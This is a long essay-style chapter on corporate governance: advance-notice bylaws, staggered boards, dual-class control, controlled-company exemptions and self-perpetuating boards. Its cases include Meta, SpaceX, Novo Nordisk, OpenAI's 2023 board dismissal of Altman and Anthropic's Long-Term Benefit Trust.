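Most large companies have an advance-notice bylaw, which sets a deadline for nominations, often 90 to 120 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. It also lists what the nominating shareholder must disclose. This gives everyone time to examine the candidates. But if the disclosure requirements are broad enough, a board can nearly always find something missing and reject the nomination.

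AIM ImmunoTech, a small drug company, rejected a shareholder's nomination in 2022 because he had not disclosed that he was working with others, including an investor named Ted Kellner. Schulte's *Delaware Supreme Court Strikes Improper Advance Notice Bylaws in Kellner* (2024) recounts how a judge effectively upheld the rejection and AIM then adopted broad new disclosure rules. Kellner nominated candidates in 2023, and the board rejected those too.

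In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a court should first ask whether a bylaw is valid on its face, meaning that it could operate lawfully in some circumstances, and then whether the board adopted or used it for a proper purpose. Most of AIM's bylaws passed the first test, but the court refused to enforce any of them because the board had adopted them to thwart Kellner, as Hunton's *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Closely Watched Challenge to Advance Notice Bylaws* explains. Kellner still got no seats, because he had given misleading answers and the court granted him no further relief. A board that adopts strict bylaws before any challenger appears is safer, since it is hard to show that the board meant to stop a particular person.

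A staggered (or classified) board protects most directors from being voted out in any one year. Phillips 66, an oil refiner, had only four seats up for election in 2025. The hedge fund Elliott nominated four candidates and won two of the seats, but even winning all four would have left its candidates in a minority. Investors dislike staggered boards. All eight shareholder proposals to end them that reached a vote in the first half of 2026 passed, with average support of 82%, according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore.

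Minimum ownership requirements are a newer defense. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders who own $1 million of stock or 3% of the company, and who solicit holders of 67% of the voting power. These requirements don't apply to director nominations. A separate Texas law lets companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf.

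Tesla adopted the 3% ownership requirement for shareholder suits in May 2025, within days of the law taking effect. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock. Richard Tornetta owned nine shares when he sued over Musk's pay. Tesla's shareholders can still run a contest for board seats, but they can largely no longer use lawsuits to get evidence of how the directors behaved, which a challenger would want.

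A company needs its shareholders' approval to move to a state with such rules. From January 2025 to May 2026, 14 Delaware companies without a controlling or large insider shareholder proposed moving to Texas or Nevada, and Crozier and colleagues found that only six of the proposals passed.

### What a contest costs the directors

In *Shareholder Democracy in Play*, Fos and Tsoutsoura (2014) studied all US proxy contests from 1996 to 2010. Directors of targeted companies held fewer board seats afterwards, both at those companies and at companies that had not been targeted.

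Directors of badly run companies might lose seats on other boards even without a contest, so Fos and Tsoutsoura compared directors within staggered boards. If a nine-member board elects three directors a year and a challenger appears in 2008, only the three whose terms end that year face the contest, though all nine share responsibility for the company's results. The company set that schedule long before the challenge. Directors up for election lost 45% more seats on other boards than their colleagues did.

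This is strong evidence that the contest itself hurts directors' careers. The main doubt is timing, because challengers may wait until the weakest directors are up for election, and those directors might have lost seats anyway. The result supports Fama's view that poor oversight hurts directors in the wider market for their services. It also suggests the less welcome possibility that some directors settle with an activist to protect their seats at other companies, whether or not the activist is right.

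### Changes to voting in 2025 and 2026

Shareholders won many of their rights over elections, including proxy access, through Rule 14a-8, which makes a company put eligible shareholder proposals on its own proxy card. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes over which proposals a company could leave out. On September 16, 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and company documents. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority. Abolishing the rule would not directly change nominations, which it doesn't cover, but it would make it more expensive for shareholders to propose ending a staggered board.

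The SEC also proposed to end notices of exempt solicitation, which are filings investors use to publicize withhold campaigns. In November 2026, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) predicted that the SEC would adopt its proposals with few changes, though lawsuits may follow.

ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have over 90% of the market for voting advice, face antitrust investigations, state lawsuits and new state disclosure laws (A&O Shearman, *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege*, 2026). The disclosure laws generally apply when an adviser recommends a vote against management, and courts have blocked several of them for now. Glass Lewis plans to replace its single set of voting recommendations with four sets from September 2027 (Gunderson Dettmer, *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed 'Four Perspectives'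 Proxy Voting Research Model*, 2026). A challenger could then no longer win over all of Glass Lewis's clients with a single recommendation. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that votes in 2026 still differed sharply depending on what ISS had recommended.

JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisory firms for US votes in 2026. Its own AI system, Proxy IQ, analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026). Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, said investment advisers may use AI to help decide votes but should not let it replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Saffari now tells companies to consider how AI will interpret their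 disclosures. Management writes those disclosures, so it may learn to tailor them to the software that recommends how to vote on management's own slate.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each split their voting staff into two teams that decide independently. In Crozier and colleagues' experience, the two teams have often voted alike so far. Revised SEC guidance has made index funds warier of pressing companies, because a fund that does so may have to file the more detailed disclosures required of shareholders seeking to influence control of a company.

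Exxon has found a new source of votes in its small shareholders, who can give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting, with the option to exclude contested elections and mergers. About 75% of the shares held by individual investors went unvoted at its 2025 meeting, according to *2026 Proxy Season* (Ahmadi, 2026). The program is voluntary and shareholders can override the instruction, but it partly revives the arrangement Berle and Means described, in which management cast the votes of absent shareholders.

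### Better directors or impatient investors?

The case for contests is that they bring in directors the chief executive would not have chosen, often when the company is doing badly. Even an unsuccessful threat may make a nominating committee more careful. Investors seem to welcome contests. Fos (2017), in *The Disciplinary Effects of Proxy Contests*, found that target companies' shares rose by an average of up to 6.5% more than the market would predict around the announcement of contests from 1994 to 2012.

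Critics respond that activists want a quick profit and leave others with the consequences. An activist that plans to sell within two years gains if the company cuts research and uses the money to buy back shares, even if the cuts hurt the company in the fifth year. In the third quarter of 2026, 58% of activists' demands related to mergers, sales and breakups, according to Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026), which draws on figures from Barclays. Peirce's objection that the universal card has no minimum holding period reflects the same concern.

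The 6.5% gain measures what investors expected within days, which may include the hope of a takeover at a high price, so it doesn't settle the argument. If prices reflect the distant future well, a fund can't raise them by damaging the company's later profits, and much of the critics' case fails. Otherwise, the gain could come at the expense of long-term holders. A sale of the whole company is easier to judge, since long-term holders receive the same price as everyone else.

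The critics have a stronger argument about settlements, where an activist only has to persuade a board that wants to avoid a fight. In a contested vote, it has to persuade the long-term holders. Engine No. 1, for example, could not have won a seat without the index funds' votes.

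## Controlling shareholders and exemptions from independence rules

A chief executive who holds a majority of the votes elects the directors himself, and no rival candidate can win without his support. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, holds about 61% of the votes. Most chief executives can only influence the people who choose directors, as Musk had to do at Tesla, where he held about a fifth of the votes. Exxon's chief executive kept his seat in 2021 because other shareholders voted for him.

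In managerial-power theory, a large shareholder is one of the better checks on a chief executive, but that check disappears when they are the same person. Such a chief executive is spending partly his own money, though, so it matters how much of the company he owns as well as how many votes he has.

### Half the votes with a tenth of the shares

A dual-class company issues two kinds of shares with different voting rights. Usually the public gets shares with one vote each, and the founders keep shares with ten. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which the founders hold 9.1 million. Their shares carry 91 million votes and everyone else's carry 90.9 million, so they win every election while owning just over one-eleventh of the company. In general, if a founder's share has *k* votes, control requires just over 1/(*k* + 1) of the shares. With 20 votes a share, that fraction falls to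 4.8%.

A controller who gets the company to overpay him by $100 million bears $51 million of the loss himself if he owns 51% of the shares, but only $9.1 million if he owns 9.1%.

Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network. At the annual meeting in May 2026, Meta (2026) counted 1,758 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Zuckerberg holds nearly all the Class B shares, which made up 16% of the shares present and 66% of the votes.

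SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, went further when it listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%. Holders of its ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk could lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors. If such a class made up 5% of a company's shares, it would carry about 34% of the votes, but someone who owned just over half the class, or just over 2.5% of all shares, would choose most of the board.

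In early 2026 SpaceX's board also granted Musk about 1.3 billion ten-vote shares, which he can vote before he earns them. To earn them, he has to reach a series of market-value targets and, depending on the award, either establish a colony of a million people on Mars or build data centers in space. The shares carry 13 billion votes, about 23 times as many as the shares SpaceX planned to sell to the public would carry. The directors have therefore increased the voting power that determines whether they keep their seats.

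### The controlled-company exemption

The NYSE and Nasdaq exempt a company from some of their independence rules if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. Under Section 303A.00 of the NYSE's manual, such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or nominating and pay committees made up of independent directors. Nasdaq's Rule 5615 lifts the equivalent requirements. Audit committee members must still be independent under the exchanges' rules and the stricter federal rule. Both exchanges also require directors to meet without management.

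Nasdaq justifies the exemption on the grounds that majority owners have a right to choose directors and set executives' pay. That makes sense for a parent company that owns 80% of a subsidiary's shares, since it bears 80% of the losses from a bad choice. But the exemption depends on votes, so a founder with most of the votes and only 9.1% of the shares gets it too.

A company that uses the exemption has to disclose this and explain why it qualifies. SpaceX said on the cover of its prospectus that it intended to use the exemption. Its pay and nominations committee was to consist of Ira Ehrenpreis as chair, Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek. SpaceX says that Ehrenpreis and Nosek qualify as independent under Nasdaq's rules, so it evidently needs the exemption because of Gracias. Ehrenpreis and Gracias both approved Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla, and McCormick found that neither was independent of Musk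 when they did. The audit committee was to start with two independent members, including the former Tesla director Steve Jurvetson, and add a third within a year.

Meta qualifies for the same exemption but largely meets the ordinary standards. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 11 of its 12 nominees as independent, and only independent directors sit on the committee that handles pay and nominations.

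Anthropic, the AI developer that listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, is also a controlled company, but its chief executive doesn't elect the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the directors, in practice four of the seven, and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

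Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four can direct it, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one vote. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying CNBC, attributes the controlled-company status to the trust's power over the board. An investor therefore can't tell from a company's "controlled" status whether its executives or someone else chooses the board.

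### Who counts as a controller in Delaware

Delaware has its own definition, because deals between a company and its controlling stockholder face extra conditions. Since Senate Bill 21 in 2025, § 144 of the code has recognized three routes to control:

- holding a majority of the votes in the election of directors, or of those directors who make up a majority of the board;
- having the right, by contract or otherwise, to get one's own choices elected to most of the seats;
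- holding at least a third of the votes and having managerial authority over the company, if together they give power equivalent to a majority holder's.

This definition replaced a court-made test that set no minimum stake for shareholders with less than half the votes and that could be met by dominating a single deal. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court found that Alcatel controlled Lynch, a telecommunications company, with 43.3% of the shares. One of Alcatel's representatives on the board had told the other directors that they had to do what a 43% owner told them. Alcatel might well meet the new test too, though Musk at Tesla would not.

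The new test helps companies know in advance which rules apply. But a founder who runs the company with 34% of the votes may be a controller, while one who dominates an equally deferential board with 32% is legally an ordinary executive. Boards can also keep a chief executive's voting power just below the threshold.

The exchanges and Delaware define control differently, so a chief executive with 40% of the votes could be a controlling stockholder under Delaware law even though his company must follow all of the NYSE's independence rules. Anthropic is harder to classify. Its trust appears to meet the Delaware definition because it picks most of the directors, although it has no economic stake. The founders' share has a majority of the votes on most matters but can't elect most of the board, so a court would have to decide which of these facts matters.

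### Independent of the company, elected by the controller

A director at a controlled company can have no job, contract or friendship that links her to the controller and still depend on him for her seat. If the board isn't classified, he can usually also remove her at any time. Delaware's heightened presumption that a director is disinterested doesn't take this dependence into account.

All 11 of Meta's independent directors joined after Zuckerberg, the twelfth director, became chief executive. Co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, is therefore 11/12, or 0.92. This is typical of a company whose founder never left, so it doesn't show that the directors are lenient, but none of them has overseen another chief executive at Meta.

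Ordinary vote totals are a poor measure of outside shareholders' support for these directors. If holders of 80% of the Class A shares present in May had opposed a nominee and all Class B holders had supported her, she would still have received 73% of the votes. This led to a shareholder proposal that Meta publish the results for each class separately. Meta argued that its existing disclosures were enough. Investors can estimate the Class A result by assuming that Zuckerberg voted with the board, but they can't check that assumption.

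*Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), by Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, proposes giving public investors the power to elect some of the independent directors, or at least to block their appointment or removal. Those directors would have a special role only in decisions where the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders', such as his pay or the company's purchase of another business he owns. He would still elect most of the board and set the company's strategy. In Italy, minority shareholders can already elect a director from their own slate, and in Israel they can keep certain outside directors in office against the controller's wishes.

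One objection is that the controller would stop confiding in a board that included people he had not chosen. Adams and Ferreira describe this drawback of tough directors in their theory of friendly boards. A second objection is that public investors might choose badly. Index funds have little reason to study candidates at thousands of companies, so a hedge fund that wants a quick sale could heavily influence the choice. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that these directors would have little power outside conflicted decisions, which limits the harm they could do to the company's strategy.

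The same limit also weakens the proposal, because most mistakes a founder can make aren't conflicts of interest in the legal sense. A chief executive who spends tens of billions on a product nobody wants has not enriched himself, so the directors the public elected would have no special say over the decision.

### What investors lose, and when

*Extreme Governance*, by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010), compared US dual-class companies with different splits between votes and ownership. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the shares and worth less when insiders held more of the votes. Founders choose these arrangements, so the researchers also used characteristics that predict dual-class status but shouldn't otherwise affect value. Those estimates were similar but less statistically certain.

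*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, 2009) found that where the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership was wider, chief executives earned more, companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and investors put a lower value on each dollar of cash the company held. One would expect these problems when the person in control pays only a small part of the cost.

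Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar single-class ones but lose this advantage within about six to nine years of listing. A founder's knowledge may matter most when the company is young, and founders often sell shares later while keeping their votes.

This is the main argument for a sunset clause, which converts the founders' shares to ordinary ones after a set period or an event such as the founder's death or departure. In *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported that companies with and without sunset clauses had similar valuations soon after listing, but after seven years or more, those without traded at a significant discount. This doesn't prove that the clauses work, because founders who accept one may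 be more confident, or more considerate of outside investors, than those who refuse.

### The case for founders, and the case for a deadline

Founders argue that they need protection from investors who care mainly about the next few quarters. Meta told shareholders in 2026 that its share structure lets the board and management focus on the long term. Anthropic's founders can also point to the company's charter, which requires it to weigh the public interest as well as profit. The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC' to promote public* reports that Anthropic's filing warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with even the long-term financial interests of shareholders. If an AI developer has to delay an unsafe but profitable product, shareholders with a majority of votes might replace the directors who decided to wait.

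In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead considers founder control at AI companies a dangerous experiment. She concedes that the founders have a point, because most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis met the standards of good governance on paper.

Public investors may not be so impatient. Anthropic's offering valued it at about $1.1 trillion even though it had just had a quarterly operating loss of $567 million and had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But buying shares with little voting power doesn't show how investors would behave if they could replace the board. The deeper problem with the founders' argument is that control protects bad long-term plans as well as good ones, and outsiders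 often can't tell them apart until years later.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that dual-class structures should expire after a fixed term unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them. They don't expect controllers to give up their extra votes voluntarily. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that would be worth $2 billion more without his control. He would gain $200 million by giving up control. If control is worth $300 million to him in pay, prestige and security, he will keep it, even though shareholders as a whole would be better off if he didn't.

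A deadline on a founder's control also has drawbacks. A founder who expects to lose control in two years may avoid projects that take five years to pay off, or sell the company while he can still choose the buyer. The option to extend the deadline reduces this problem only if he trusts the other shareholders to recognize good work.

Adding a sunset clause later is very hard. In 2026 a shareholder proposal asked Meta to move to one vote per share, suggesting a seven-year phase-out (PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). Even if every Class A share at the May meeting had been voted for the proposal, it would have received 34% of the votes.

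Controlling shareholders can also try to prolong their control. In October 2026 Meta's board approved a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting share for each share held. Zuckerberg could eventually sell all of his new shares and still have 61% of the votes, though his ownership would fall from about 13% to about 6.5%. Shareholders, including the California teachers' pension fund, filed ten lawsuits, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. The company says it wants flexibility to pay for its AI investments. It has agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial that starts in April 2027 (CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*).

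The Court of Chancery has blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet security company, though it has let the company seek an immediate review (Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). The Legal 500 concludes that founders should write their control into the charter before selling any shares to the public. Anthropic did so, and its founders' share has no time limit.

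## Boards that choose their own members

At a company like Meta, one person can elect every director. Other organizations have no electorate, and the sitting directors choose new directors, which makes the board self-perpetuating.

Charities, private universities and foundations often have boards that fill their own seats. A nonprofit corporation can have members who elect its directors, as many clubs do, but if it has no members, the board chooses new directors. Some boards combine the two methods. At Yale, alumni elect six trustees and the board fills ten other seats.

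Shareholders of a listed company can at least nominate rival candidates for its board, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon, but nobody can do this with a self-perpetuating board.

### Why anyone would want one

Suppose a widow leaves $50 million and a building to house orphans. If the orphanage had shareholders, they could elect directors who would sell the building and pay out the money. A board that answers to no owners can refuse to do this. The same reasoning leads some founders to leave their companies to foundations.

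When a board chooses its own members, a bad choice of director can lead to more bad choices. Suppose a charity has nine directors, one retires each year, and the remaining eight elect a successor by majority vote. If six of the nine defer to the chief executive, at least five of the eight voters will too, whoever retires. They can elect another deferential director every time, so after nine years the whole board could be deferential.

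Outsiders can do little about this. Donors and the people a charity serves usually have no right to sue over how it is run, so enforcement often falls to the state attorney general, who may step in if directors enrich themselves but is unlikely to act just because a board is too close to its chief executive.

There is little evidence on how nonprofit executives influence recruitment. American charities disclose who their directors are but not who suggested them, so nobody can repeat Ferri and colleagues' count of recommendations for them. In a 2005 Urban Institute survey of more than 5,000 US nonprofits, boards on which the chief executive had a vote tended to be less active in financial oversight, as did boards that recruited largely among their members' friends. But 70% of the nonprofits had trouble finding directors, so many may have recruited friends because nobody else would serve.

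### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has public shareholders, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls it. Through a holding company, the foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Denmark has many foundation-owned companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that they borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other companies. The lower management turnover could reflect patience or weak oversight.

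In 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies of its drugs. The company and the foundation replaced the chief executive and then restructured the board, according to Insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would leave. They had wanted to add new expertise gradually, but the foundation wanted a bigger change at once.

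The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Sørensen criticized the old board for reacting too slowly to the American market, and the company then nominated two experienced drug executives, Jan van de Winkel and Ramona Sequeira. Chopping (2026) reports in *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* that he is supposed to hold the post for two or three years. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.6% of the shares, abstained on both his appointment and his re-election because of concerns about shareholder protection. The fund could not have stopped him, because 77% of the votes were in his favor.

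The foundation helped remove the chief executive, so it clearly wasn't taking orders from him. Yet the person with the most influence over Novo Nordisk's board is a former chief executive, who now judges managers dealing with decisions that date from his own tenure. He knows the business far better than most outside directors could. But if the company's trouble began under him, he has a reason not to examine that period, and public shareholders can't replace him.

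### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors elected and removed one another by majority vote, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a board seat.

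OpenAI's board had nine directors at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Three of the six were executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

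The vacancies mattered because four directors are a majority of six but not of nine. Sutskever later testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

### The dispute over Toner's seat

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote an academic paper on how AI developers can show that their commitments to safety are sincere. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with the decision by Anthropic, a competitor, to delay its own chatbot. Altman complained that a director's criticism could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and he spoke to other directors about removing her.

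The two sides disagree about those conversations. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to *The New Yorker*, a person familiar with Altman's view conceded that he had been clumsy but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone. Altman's complaint about the article was not merely self-serving. Sutskever, who soon voted to dismiss him, testified that he too had thought it close to inappropriate.

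Removing Toner alone would have left three directors who were prepared to act against Altman and two who were not. If the board had then given her seat to an ally of his, it would have been split three to three, without the majority needed to dismiss him.

### The dismissal and its reversal

On November 17, 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

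Much of the evidence behind the decision came from other executives. In a sworn deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI* in October 2025, Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him for a memo. It ran to 52 pages and accused Altman of a pattern of lying and setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked many of the claims with the people involved. He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

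The four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court reversed the decision. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, that was in doubt without him. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.

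By November 22 the two sides had a deal. Altman came back as chief executive but not as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, the former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

The old board formally elected its successors, since nobody else could, but the directors negotiated the names with Altman's side while nearly the entire staff was threatening to leave. Employees had suggested Taylor in their letter. The outgoing directors still won some concessions, including Altman's temporary absence from the board and an outside investigation.

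The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new directors. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's findings that the old board had acted within its discretion, that trust had broken down, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that day along with three new directors. Besides Altman, D'Angelo was the only director who had served before the dismissal.

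Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experience showed that a company can't be trusted to govern itself when so much money is at stake. Taylor and Summers replied there that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made the dismissal necessary. Outsiders can't fully settle this disagreement because OpenAI published only a summary of the review's findings.

The trial in Musk's lawsuit didn't settle it either. In 2026 the jury found that he had brought his claims too late, and it did not judge the board's conduct.

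I find the process harder to defend than the decision. The board had four votes and a real grievance, but it gave employees no reason to believe it and had apparently not prepared for them to side with Altman. Even so, the episode would discourage a better-prepared board, because its directors would know what happened to this one.

### OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. These officials rarely intervene, but here they had an unusually large asset to protect, and a public fight had drawn their attention.

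In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The foundation appoints all the group's directors and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the group's board.

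Nearly everyone else, including Altman, sat on both boards when the new structure began. If the foundation wanted to replace the group's directors for being too close to management, most of the people deciding would be those same directors.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to separate the people who choose directors from the directors themselves. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic gave the Trust a special class of stock, Class T, in 2023, and the number of directors it could elect and remove was to grow to a majority within four years. The Trust also gets notice of certain major actions. It can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to act through the directors it elects.

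Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the Trust is a self-perpetuating board that elects most of Anthropic's board.

By late 2026 the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Two had left by April 2024, and the Trust then had three members for over a year. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and that two more founding trustees had finished their terms. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke followed in July, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs took the fifth place in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The other member is the national security expert Richard Fontaine.

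The January announcement said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", a detail missing from the 2023 account. Consultation could mean a courtesy call before the announcement or something close to a veto. The SEC rule on disclosing who recommended a nominee covers directors, not trustees, so outsiders may never learn who first suggested Cuéllar.

The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic listed six other directors. The Trust had also chosen three of them, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. The other three were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi.

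All five outside directors joined while Dario Amodei was chief executive, so they would count as co-opted whether the trustees found them or Amodei suggested them.

### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and allowed for changing it. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees, and the required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew.

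*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if stockholders can overrule or abolish the Trust, it can act only in ways they will tolerate. The post added that outsiders could not judge how serious this was because Anthropic had not published the details. The Trust would be fairly weak if the threshold for overruling it were 60% and a few large investors held the shares, but hard to overrule if the threshold were 90% and shares were widely held.

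Anthropic's defense was that it rarely gets a new structure right the first time. Nobody could correct the mistakes in a trust that can't be amended, and no electorate could remove trustees who went badly wrong. That is a fair point about any self-perpetuating body, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds had to be private.

The post also raises the concern that the company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the Trust agreement in court, which seems less troubling. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees ignored it, so Delaware law lets the agreement name someone else who can. The right to enforce the agreement doesn't include a right to rewrite it, though an investor could still pressure the trustees by threatening to sue.

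Going public answered much of the complaint about secrecy. The trust agreement and the founders' agreement are exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 of the registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The redactions Rijo describes are in the commercial contracts. Before that, outsiders had to rely on the company's summary for about three years.

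### The founders' share

The filing also complicated the question of who could overrule the Trust, because the founders' share carries just over half the votes on general matters. If an override required a hypothetical two-thirds of all votes, and the founders' share counted, the founders would need only about a third of the remaining votes. The other stockholders could never reach two-thirds without the founders, so the share would protect the Trust from outside investors but make it easier for the founders to overrule.

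In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders get a separate class of stock, Class E, which can vote on a few special matters. He adds that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This may favor employees who care about the mission, but those employees also work for the founders.

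The founders elect the other three directors and also have a formal role in nominations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows. According to Rijo, the chief executive also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, though those votes add little on matters where the founders already have a majority.

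The founders' power is supposed to end when their and the employees' special shares disappear. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, this happens after a 450-day transition, which starts if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. The board will then have staggered three-year terms. The Trust would still choose most of the directors, without a founders' vote to check it. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company by then, but regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

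Unlike the founders, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Each founder held about 240 million shares in September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. The trustees don't profit if an unsafe product sells well, but they also lose nothing if they fail to look closely, and they depend on the company for most of what they know about it.

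### Could management shape the choosers?

| | Who chooses the directors | Management's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation, with 77% of the votes | A former chief executive chairs the foundation |
| OpenAI in 2023 | The directors themselves | Executives held half the seats, and staff could threaten to leave |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The foundation's board | The chief executive sits on it, along with most of the group's directors |
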